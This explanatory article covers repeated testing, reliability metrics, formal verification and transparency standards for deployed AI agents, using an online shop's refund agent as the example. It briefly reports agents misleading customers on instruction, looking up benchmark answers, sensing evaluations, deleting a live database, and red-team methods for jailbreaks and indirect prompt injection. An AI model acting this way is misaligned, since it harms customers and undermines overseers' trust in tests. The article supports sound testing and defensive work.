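# Regular testing of deployed AI, and standards that grade the transparency of autonomous systems

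## What is tested, what is graded, and when

Regular testing of deployed AI means checking a system throughout its working life for errors, inconsistent results, security weaknesses and waste. The tests need repeating because earlier results may no longer apply if the company switches the model behind its product or customers start asking for things nobody planned for.

Transparency grading is newer and less settled than regular testing. It applies to autonomous systems, which can make decisions themselves in response to data or a stimulus, with varying degrees of human involvement. Its supporters would give each system a level that shows how well a particular audience can learn why it behaved as it did. The main attempt so far is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE with levels from 0 to 5 for each audience.

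Supporters of regular testing have to show that it finds the faults that matter. Those who favor grading transparency have to show that it can be done in a way that helps the people who depend on these systems.

### A refund agent, from design to retirement

An online shop might want an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, with access to software tools that let it take actions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated version of this setup with seven tools, which fetch a customer's record, look up an order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send a reply.

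A written procedure governs how the agent uses its tools. The agent must confirm eligibility before it moves any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, escalate when the customer does not qualify, and claim in its reply only what the tools have shown. The refund tool does not enforce these rules. Mohammadi points out that it will pay out on an order whose eligibility the agent never checked, as a real payment interface would.

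At the design stage, nobody can run the agent yet, but people can examine its instructions and permissions. A rule such as *refund exactly the authorised amount* is specific enough to test, but *treat customers fairly* needs a definition first. The instructions themselves can also be faulty. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the company instructs its agent not to tell customers that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. An agent that follows this instruction misleads the customer, and a careful reader could catch the problem before anyone writes code.

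Before release, builders can run the whole agent against simulated customers. A common setting for this is τ-bench, a simulated service desk with a database, policy rules and tools that process refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures that tend to appear there: wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misread requests. Testers can also add traps. The refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* include two customer accounts that look alike, a request to confirm a goodwill credit that no tool can issue, and a support ticket with a planted comment in which the customer insists that a staff member has already promised a full refund.

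Such tests find only the problems their writers thought to look for. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which scores attempts by people or programs to build an agent from scratch, describes a retail agent that passed all ten of its builder's own checks but failed two-fifths of a set of tests the builder had not seen. The failures were on branches of the policy that the ten checks did not cover. This is one submission, so it gives no general failure rate, but the cause of the failures is ordinary.

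At release, the shop connects the agent to real accounts and real money, and anyone can first test the exact configuration that customers will use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability needs measured results for that configuration. A test with a stand-in payment tool doesn't show how the agent handles the real one timing out halfway through a refund.

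After an update, testers can rerun a regression suite, a fixed set of cases, to see whether something that used to work has broken. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite of core tasks and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. Wording may differ between versions, but a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of private data counts as a regression.

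*RADE* (2026) offers a number for the same purpose. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* of the system chooses for request *x*, such as answer, abstain, escalate or authorise. The drift between two consecutive versions is then

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

the probability that the two versions treat the same request differently. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 saved requests and the new version escalates 30 that the old one refunded, with no other differences. *D* is 0.03, and staff know which 30 cases to read. The change may well be an improvement. The measure also has a blind spot, since a refund of the wrong amount is still a refund, so testers have to score correctness separately. And because a fixed set ages, *RADE* pairs it with a fresh set of requests at each update.

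**Retirement.** An agent usually outlasts the model it runs on. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers withdraw model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general availability, and it advises companies to treat the move to a new model as a full release. When the agent itself is retired, staff can confirm that its payment credentials no longer work, that every open case has a new owner, and that the records will be kept longer than any dispute over an old refund could last.

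### Four properties

People who test or grade such an agent mostly care about a handful of properties, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

*Consistency* is how far a system gives the same result on repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring how often several repeated trials all succeed, which is much stricter than measuring the average success rate. If an agent handles a particular refund correctly nine times in ten, and the runs are independent, it gets eight in a row right only about 43% of the time. An agent can also be consistent but incorrect, for example by wrongly refusing every late return.

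*Robustness* is how well performance holds when inputs, tools or surroundings change, such as when a customer misspells a product name or the order system renames a field. Testers introduce such changes in a controlled way and call each one a perturbation.

*Efficiency* is the time, money, computing and energy a system uses to get a given result. Processing one refund can take several calls to a language model, so two equally accurate agents may have very different running costs.

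*Transparency* means honestly giving a particular audience information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that audience can use, so what it requires depends on the audience. A customer whose refund an AI agent refused needs a sentence or two explaining why, but someone investigating a hundred wrongful refusals needs the dated record of what the agent looked up and did.

### Why one test before release is not enough

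The simplest reason to repeat tests is chance. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) observes that an agent's score on the same task varies between runs, because both the agent and the simulated customer behave partly at random. Repetition helps, though less than people tend to expect. If a refund agent makes no mistakes in 100 independent test cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true error rate still extends to 3.6%, or about 360 bad refunds in 10,000.

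The shop probably rents its model from a provider, and Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe how providers update hosted models without explicitly changing the version. They propose written rules for how the model may behave, tests sorted by type of risk, and a gate that blocks any update that doesn't meet the requirements. In their exploratory trials across several model versions, tests aimed at specific risks exposed regressions that overall scores missed.

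A release test can block only the updates that go through it, and a test suite triggered by model changes will not run if nobody announces the change. An organization that uses another company's model therefore has to test on a regular schedule as well as after each announced change.

Parts of the system other than the model also change. *AI Assurance* notes that a single customer query may pass through a safety check, a step that classifies the request, another that rewrites it, the answer itself and finally formatting, and that each step makes its own call to a model and needs to be checked again after a change. Documents also go out of date. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician accepts, though no single component has failed. The refund agent could make the same mistake after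 the shop shortens its returns window if the old policy page is still in the index.

Customers and their requests also change. A holiday sale, for example, can bring many gift returns without receipts. Engineers call any change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy *drift*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore treats evaluation results as time-bound in its *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing, and warns that a system that works well in evaluation may do worse once people interact with it differently.

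The pre-release test is still useful because faults are cheapest to find then, and its results are the baseline for every later comparison.

### Verification, validation and the activities around them

Engineers distinguish verification from validation when they check a system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of the draft that became IEEE 7001, describes verification as the question "is this system right?" and validation as the question "is this the right system?".

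Suppose the refund agent's specification allows returns within 30 days of the order. If the agent always applies that rule correctly, it passes verification. But if the shop also sells sofas that take six weeks to arrive, buyers can never return them, and the agent fails validation. More tests against the same specification would not reveal this problem. NIST explains that validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the organisation's needs, which a developer working from a specification may not have.

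*Testing* is one way to serve either aim. NIST reserves the word for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures defined characteristics, such as the share of 500 sample requests that the agent resolves correctly. Customer interviews can be part of an evaluation, but they are not tests in this sense. The terminology is not yet settled. NIST lists its testing document as a draft outline and hopes to pass the eventual text to the international standards bodies, which may change it.

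*Monitoring* is a broader term than testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working use. In practice, testers choose their cases and usually know the right answers in advance, while monitoring deals with whatever cases customers bring, so the shop may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a refund was wrong.

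An *audit* is a systematic, independent and documented search for evidence that an organisation meets stated requirements. *Competency or management system based standards?* (2016), a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sorts audits by who carries them out: the organisation itself, its customers or a regulator, or an outside body with no stake in the result. An auditor at the shop might ask whether staff reran the regression suite after the last model change and what they did about the failures, but would not need to submit a refund request.

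*Certification* is an independent body's written assurance that something meets specific requirements. An outside audit sometimes leads to certification. According to its public page *Conformity assessment*, ISO does not certify anything itself, so a company that wants a certificate has to go to a separate certification body.

### What a standard is, and what it applies to

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out agreed terms, methods or conditions. Companies follow most standards by choice, unless a law or contract requires them to.

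Some standards give guidance and others set requirements. Winfield and colleagues class IEEE 7001 as a standard that sets requirements, whereas the British standard BS 8611 is a guide to the ethical design of robots. A checker can reach a verdict only on a requirement. For example, no developer could fail the guidance *Developers should consider explaining refusals*. But a checker could test a system against the requirement *The system shall record the reason for every refusal* by looking for the reasons in its records.

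Standards also differ in whether they apply to a product, which can pass or fail, or to the way an organisation runs its affairs. The best known of the second kind is ISO 9001, on quality management. People often confuse the two, so *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, explains that a certificate does not imply that a product is superior or that the product itself is certified. A shop with an ISO 9001 certificate could still run a refund agent that makes mistakes, but its customers can expect the shop to handle complaints, trace the causes of errors and take steps to stop them recurring.

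There is also product certification, which checks a product or service against stated requirements (IAF, *What is certification?*, 2021). It suits a kettle better than an AI agent that handles refunds, because kettles sold next year will be much like the one the laboratory tested, while the agent's underlying model may be replaced before the certificate expires.

### Why outsiders need the records

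Testing and transparency both matter when someone outside the company that runs an agent wants to know whether it works. An experiment by Mohammadi shows how little such a person can tell from the agent's replies. Mohammadi took 100 correct runs of a simulated refund desk and produced 300 faulty ones, each with a single deliberate error. Four of the six types of error, including issuing a refund without the eligibility check, left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

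A language model acting as judge then read only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. It could not tell the two apart because the request and reply were identical in both cases. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of the hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

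Because the errors were artificial and Mohammadi chose their mix, the percentages don't measure how often real agents fail. The zero result still applies outside the test, because a customer or journalist who sees only the replies has the same information as the first judge. Even the judge that checked each step often missed invented promises added to the reply. It caught one of the four promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts.

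Outsiders would need fairly specific information. Winfield and colleagues suggest that at higher levels of transparency a safety certifier may need the source code and everything required to repeat the developer's own checks, including test metrics and benchmarks. Pan and colleagues want logs that tie each task to the system's configuration, the tools it used, the permissions it had and the result. They allow for protecting sensitive content, such as customers' personal details in refund logs, as long as enough remains to reconstruct the event.

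The shop is itself an outsider to the model it uses. NIST points out that the developer of a model understands the model but seldom sees how others use it, while the user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. So even if the shop reruns its refund cases every night, it can learn that its provider has altered the model only when a case comes out differently.

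## Laboratory tests for errors and inconsistency

If a deployed AI gives a different result for the same refund case, the provider may have changed the model, or the difference may be due to chance. Testers distinguish the two by repeating the task under identical conditions, then changing one thing at a time.

Testers first record the configuration, including the model version, its instructions, the tools and the settings. They choose tasks whose right answers they already know, and reset the simulated shop before every run so that refunds from earlier runs don't remain in the database. They run each task several times under these conditions to get a baseline. They then introduce a perturbation, such as a payment tool that times out, and compare the new results with the baseline. They also record every step, since the final reply may not show that the system broke a rule.

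*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton University, quantifies this procedure with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The scores cover four properties taken from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge dependability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. *Safety*, in the team's narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. The scores don't cover deliberate attacks, which need a different sort of test.

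The scores describe how an agent behaved under test and are not failure rates. Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The team argues that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because users can ask them anything, the software around them keeps changing, and a correct result reached by an unsafe route may or may not count as a failure. The shop therefore cannot use a high score to predict how many bad refunds the agent will make next month.

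### Repeating the same task

Let *p*ₜ be the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Then

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². A task that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong scores 1, and a task that it gets right half the time scores 0. Readers found a mistake in how an early preprint stated this calculation, so anyone using it should take it from the version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

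Two imaginary refund agents show what the score adds to plain accuracy.

| | Ordinary return | Late return | Return without receipt | Successes | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 12/15 | (1 + 0.36 + 0.04)/3 ≈ 0.47 |
| Agent B | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 12/15 | (1 + 1 + 0.04)/3 = 0.68 |

Both agents succeed 80% of the time. Agent B fails only on returns without a receipt, so the shop could send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest. Agent A fails occasionally on two kinds of request, and the shop can't tell in advance which customers' requests will fail.

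Running each task only five times inflates the score. An agent whose success on each task is a coin toss should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2. With one run per task, every agent scores a perfect 1.

The other consistency scores measure how similar an agent's actions are across runs of the same task. For each pair of runs, the team compares the mix of actions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. It also compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average difference. For example, an agent might look up the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility and pay, then on the next run look up the order before the customer. The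 mix is identical, so that score is 1, but matching the order takes two substitutions in a sequence of five, so the order score is 0.6.

An agent's use of resources, such as money, time or calls to a tool, can also vary between runs. For each resource, the team divides the standard deviation across successful runs by the mean. It then averages these ratios over the resources and takes *e* to the power of minus that average. An agent with an average ratio of 0.5 scores *e*^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, route and resources.

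People don't always want an agent to be consistent. Someone using one to brainstorm would be annoyed by the same ten ideas each morning. The team accepts this and suggests leaving out the scores that don't suit the job. Consistent outcomes still matter for refunds, though a shop might not care in which order the agent opens its files.

A more basic objection is that better models will make these tests unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. The team answers that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are well short of. A shop would still prefer Agent B to Agent A, although the two are equally accurate.

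### How many runs are enough

If an agent handles a given request correctly 80% of the time, the chance that five independent runs all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is above 99.9%. Researchers report both figures, usually labeling the first pass^5 and the second pass@5. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can look at five drafts and keep the best, but a shop that pays real money on every run needs pass^5.

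One bad night of test results is weak evidence that an agent has got worse. An agent with a steady 80% success rate has about a 26% chance of passing three or fewer of five runs. If a refund case passed five out of five runs last week and three out of five after an update, the update may have had no effect.

Rare failures need far more runs. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need this chance to be no more than 5% when *r* is 0.01, which gives

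*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299.

The test takes about 300 runs with no failures. Testers who use the usual two-sided interval need about 370, because that interval also allows for error in the other direction. If one run fails, the 300 rises to about 470.

The number of clean runs needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter. The Princeton team notes that the top safety level in industrial control requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. By the same formula, showing this would take about 300,000 clean runs. Few shops could pay for that many conversations with a simulated customer, and they would have to repeat them each time the model changed.

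The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating sixty requests five times gives 300 runs but still tests only sixty requests, and an agent that mishandles gift cards can pass every run if none of the requests involves one. Agents within a system may not be independent either. A shop might add an agent to check the refund agent's work and assume that, if each misses one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the rates this way and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, the checker would miss every error the refund agent made.

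One approach is to test where failures are likely. Pan and colleagues borrow the idea of accelerated testing from engineers who run parts hot or fast to wear them out sooner. For AI, testers can run more task cycles, feed in faulty or unusual inputs, or make operating conditions worse. This finds weaknesses with less effort, but the failure rate under such conditions is not the rate in service. To estimate the rate in service, testers would have to know how often the harsh conditions occur, and most new services have no record of that.

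### Changing the conditions

The Princeton team measures robustness with one formula for three kinds of change:

robustness = min(accuracy under the change / baseline accuracy, 1).

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy after a change, such as customers rewording their requests, divided by its baseline accuracy. This separates robustness from skill. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% correct scores 0.9, while one that gets 40% correct with or without the change scores a perfect 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the accuracy figure.

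To test rewording, the team had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. The simulated customer kept up that style for the rest of the conversation. Paraphrasing can change a task's meaning. In one of the team's published examples, from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, a traveller with three checked bags becomes a traveller with three bags. An airline may charge these travellers differently, so an agent could be right to give them different answers. The published procedure filters out only stray formatting and very short versions, so a tester who copies it should have someone read the paraphrases first.

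To simulate changes in an agent's surroundings, the team changed the format of the data but not its content. They renamed the field flight_number to flightNumber, rewrote 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM, and wrapped the database's reply in an extra layer. An ordinary software update may change a company's systems in the same ways, and an agent that relied on the old format would break.

The team also injected faults into the tools, with a 20% chance of one on each call. The most common were timeouts (30% of faults), server errors (25%), refusals because of too many requests (20%) and lost connections (15%). The rest were incomplete, garbled or empty replies.

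The published pseudocode suggests that this test is milder than it sounds. The software around the tool retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovering, so all three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the code ran as printed, about 2% of calls ended in a fault that the agent itself had to deal with, and an agent that made ten calls would meet at least one such fault in roughly a fifth of its tasks. This low fault rate matters for interpreting the results, because almost every model did well on the test.

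### Confidence and harm

After each task, the team asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had got the task right. Other methods, such as training a separate predictor on past runs, estimate confidence better, but most companies that rent a model can't easily use them. Asking the agent is cheap and works through the ordinary interface.

*Calibration* compares these ratings with what happened. Testers sort the tasks into bins by confidence, and for each bin *b* they take the gap between average confidence *c̄* and actual success rate *ȳ*:

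calibration = 1 − Σ_b (*n*_b/*N*) |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of tasks in the bin and *N* the total. *Discrimination* is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. The *Brier* score combines the two in 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², where *c*ᵢ is the confidence on task *i* and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

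Suppose an agent gets seven refunds in ten right and always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help staff find the three in ten that are wrong. A second agent, just as accurate, reports 95% confidence on the refunds it gets right and 30% on the others. Its calibration is only 0.875, but staff can find every error by checking the refunds with low ratings. The second agent does better on the Brier score, which the team uses as its overall measure of predictability, with 0.97 against 0.79 for the first.

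Safety has two parts. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. *Harm severity* looks only at the tasks in which it did break one. Each gets a weight for its worst violation, 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. Together they give

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity),

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity.

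The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team leaves safety out because the worst harms are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 of 100 tasks, three times trivially (severity 0.25 each) and once by paying thousands of pounds to a stranger (severity 1). Its compliance is 0.96, the average severity of its violations is (3 × 0.25 + 1)/4 ≈ 0.44, and its safety score is about 0.98. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the four violations together would lower the total by less than half a point in a hundred. The team therefore treats safety as a separate constraint that gains on the other measures cannot offset.

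Even the separate safety score depends on how the severity thresholds are set. A language model grades each violation from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high, with exposure of personal data as an example. But the formula counts grades above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Anyone using the safety score to compare two agents should check these settings first.

### What fifteen models scored

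The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. GAIA contributed 165 questions that need web searches, files or calculations and have short factual answers. τ-bench, the simulated service desk, contributed 26 airline tasks. An airline task counts as a success only if the final state of the database matches the correct one. The team ran each task five times and set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the wording, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

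Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, even among the latest models. The team suggests that consistent behaviour is easier at a service desk with few tools than on the open web, but says that task difficulty or the test procedure may also contribute.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. They tended to pick the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and does not always choose the same one. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the questions got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

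Nearly all models coped with broken tools and renamed fields. But faults rarely got past the retries, so this is weak evidence that an agent would cope with serious problems at a payment provider, and the team calls its changes a limited sample of what happens in deployment. Rewording caused more trouble, and many models lost accuracy when a request was written less tidily but meant the same. The losses were larger on GAIA. A misread request at a service desk still leads to one of a few possible actions, whereas on the web it can send the agent on the wrong search from the start.

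Calibration clearly improved. Older models were often confident in wrong answers, while the confidence of recent ones, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, is closer to their actual success rates. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench, from a low starting point, but stayed flat or worsened on GAIA. For most models, a manager who used the confidence ratings to choose which cases to check would have done no better than picking at random. Only the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have done somewhat better than random.

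The newest models also broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench. That should matter more to a shop than the drop in total violations.

The team acknowledges several limits to these findings. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each was run with a single scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. Pan and colleagues cite fault experiments that also suggest reliability depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. Testing at a temperature of zero may overstate the agents' consistency, because some perform best at a higher setting, where their results would vary more. The choice of scores is partly a matter of judgement, and developers can train towards any published score without fixing the underlying faults.

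On these tasks, a new model that scored higher was not reliably more consistent, so a company that upgrades to improve accuracy has to measure consistency again.

### Proving that a network is robust

The tests described so far try only some of the possible inputs. For a neural network, the kind of program inside these agents, mathematicians can sometimes settle a question for all inputs within a stated range. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the international standard for doing so. It is the second part of the 24029 series, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods. It was a draft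 for comment dated December 2025, and ISO/IEC has since registered a final draft for formal approval.

In formal verification, an engineer writes the network as a mathematical function and the requirement as a mathematical statement, then runs a program that looks for a proof that the network meets the requirement. The program finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. A counterexample is useful in itself because it is a specific input on which the network fails.

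A typical requirement is that small changes to a picture must not change its label. If *x* is a photograph that the network correctly labels as a car, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, the requirement reads:

for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value *i*, label(*x*′) = label(*x*).

ISO/IEC gives the example of rotating the car by up to 5 degrees. A proof for that range does not cover a rotation of 6 degrees, and it applies only to that photograph. The standard calls this a local property, while a global property holds for every possible input. Global properties are hard to state for pictures because no one can write down which sets of pixels are sensible photographs. They are easier to state for a system such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input is a meaningful quantity, such as distance or speed, with a known range.

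A network can be stable without being correct, as when it labels every picture as a car. The standard therefore pairs stability with *sensitivity*, which is how much the output varies when the inputs change. Under the standard, any comparison between networks should also use the same task, range of inputs and objective.

The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the number of changes allowed. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. There are about 17 billion ways to change one pixel, and a fast computer could try them all. If every value may move by one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has more than 1,400 digits, so a program has to check whole sets of pictures at once.

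In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we know which units pass on zero, the rest is linear arithmetic. But if 30 units could go either way within the permitted range, there may be about a billion combinations to check, and with 60 there may be a billion billion. A larger ε or a larger network leaves more units undecided. Good solvers rule out most combinations early, but the worst case keeps growing with the number of undecided units.

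A method that takes less computation works out the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take, then uses those ranges to work out the ranges for the next layer. The ranges are often too wide. If *a* and *b* both equal *x*, and *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *a* − *b* is always 0, but a program that keeps only the two ranges calculates that the difference lies between −2 and 2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, until the program can't rule out a change of label that would never happen, and the test is inconclusive.

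The standard covers text as well as pictures, but the words in a customer's message can't be changed by a small ε as a picture can. If a message has 20 words and each could be replaced by any of five alternatives, there are more than 3,000 trillion versions, even without changing the word order. Engineers also can't just give the program a rulebook. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reported that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. Engineers therefore can't prove that the refund agent understands every customer.

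It may still be possible to prove something about a smaller part of the system. The Princeton team suggests wrapping a large agent in small components that engineers can verify. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can block any refund larger than the order, whatever the model decides, and engineers already know how to check such code. The wrapper can't determine whether the customer deserved the refund, but it limits the size of a mistake.

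Proofs about a neural network, like test results, go out of date. If the provider changes the network's parameters, the old proof no longer applies to the network in use. Operating conditions also change, so the system may receive inputs outside the range the proof covers. This is one reason the standard includes a clause on robustness in operation.

### What a laboratory result can hide

The original τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including incorrect answers and unclear instructions, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. When the team compared the full set with the clean one, every model was more accurate on the clean set, and almost all were more predictable and safer. On the full set, an agent that was confident and correct had looked overconfident when the answer key marked it wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.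 A company that builds its own refund tests can make the same mistakes, and it should suspect the answer key whenever several good models fail the same case.

Automated judges make errors too. The team used GPT-4o to read each record and decide whether the agent had broken a rule, and lists this as a weakness of the study. Even a judge that checks every step can miss a whole type of fault, as Mohammadi's did with invented promises. False alarms distort the results more as agents improve, because real violations become rarer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, the judge will flag about 2.9% of all runs, and more than two-thirds of those flags will be false. Staff can estimate both error rates and correct the total by reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged records.

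Pan and colleagues report that the ranking of agents can depend on which tasks the testers pick, how hard the tasks are and which judge marks them. They recommend splitting the variation in scores into the parts due to the agent, the task and the combination of the two. If Agent B beats Agent A only because the test contains few returns without a receipt, the split will show it. A shop that sells mostly gifts, and so gets many such returns, will then choose Agent A.

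Benchmark tasks are also short and simple. They last minutes, while a real dispute may run for a week and involve three members of staff. Pan and colleagues point to work on long conversations under pressure, in which an abrupt change in meaning sharply raised the risk that the system would contradict itself. A database check at the end of a task would also not detect that a refund was correct only by luck. Pan and colleagues would fail an agent that reaches a right answer by unsound reasoning and pass one that sees it lacks the information and hands the case to a person, whereas most benchmarks do the reverse.

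There is little direct evidence that laboratory scores predict failures in service. The Princeton team links three known failures, including a coding assistant that deleted a live database, to scores that could have predicted them. The links are plausible, but the team made them after the failures and did not test the systems as they were beforehand. Settling the question would require scoring a set of agents, releasing them, and counting their failures.

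Testing also relies on systems behaving in the laboratory as they do elsewhere. The GAIA benchmark gives agents access to the web, and researchers have caught some agents looking up benchmark answers online instead of working them out. The Princeton team therefore recommends generating new variants of tasks rather than using a fixed list.

Models may also notice that they are in a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models sort records of evaluations from records of real use. Leading models of that year did much better than chance, though worse than the people they were compared with, and both models and people did better when the records showed an agent using tools. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. But a simulated refund desk has obvious signs of being a test, such as customers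 who never stray from the subject and orders that exist only for one conversation. If a model took more care when it saw these signs, repeating the test would not reveal the change, because the model would take the same extra care on all 300 runs. Replaying real requests, with the personal details changed, removes some of the signs. Comparing the agent's conduct in the test with its conduct on similar cases from real customers is a stronger check.

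## Security testing by simulated attack

Laboratory tests break tools and reword requests at random, which imitates bad luck or a hurried customer but not a fraudster who does it on purpose. Suppose the refund agent mishandles an odd kind of message that one customer in 10,000 sends. The shop's error rate will look excellent, but a fraudster who finds that message can send it every day from as many accounts as he can open. Security testers therefore look for the worst thing an attacker can make the system do, which an average over typical requests can hide.

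Attackers also adapt. If the shop blocks one wording, a fraudster tries another, so testing with a fixed list of old attacks measures little beyond resistance to those attacks.

In testing by simulated attack, usually called *red teaming*, people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack on language models. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, while in a *prompt injection*, an outsider tries to make the system act against its user's wishes. The injection is indirect if the outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The refund agent is exposed to both kinds of attack because it talks to customers and reads old support tickets.

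### How a test runs

Testers start by listing what the attacker must not achieve, such as a refund to an account that never placed the order. A program should be able to check the records for each of these outcomes, since the agent's reply may look normal even if the attack succeeded.

Testers then decide what the attacker knows and can access. Nasr and colleagues use three levels of access: the model's internal parameters, the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or its final output alone. A fraudster writing to the refund agent normally sees only its replies. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, also limits the attacker's attempts. Its non-adaptive attacker uses the same fake pop-up and landing page against every defence. Its adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and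 change the pages after each response.

An automated attack program repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the agent's response and uses the score to propose a better one. People do the same by trial and error. On a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues studied, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human attackers 100%. The human figure combines the results of over 500 contest entrants, so a team of two testers should not expect to match it.

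Testers record every attempt, including the failures, and check by hand that each success is real. Replaying the old attacks after a fix shows only that those attacks no longer work, so testers also have to try new attacks on the fix.

### What a small success rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

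1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance reaches 95% after 299 attempts, which is also the number of clean runs needed to rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence.

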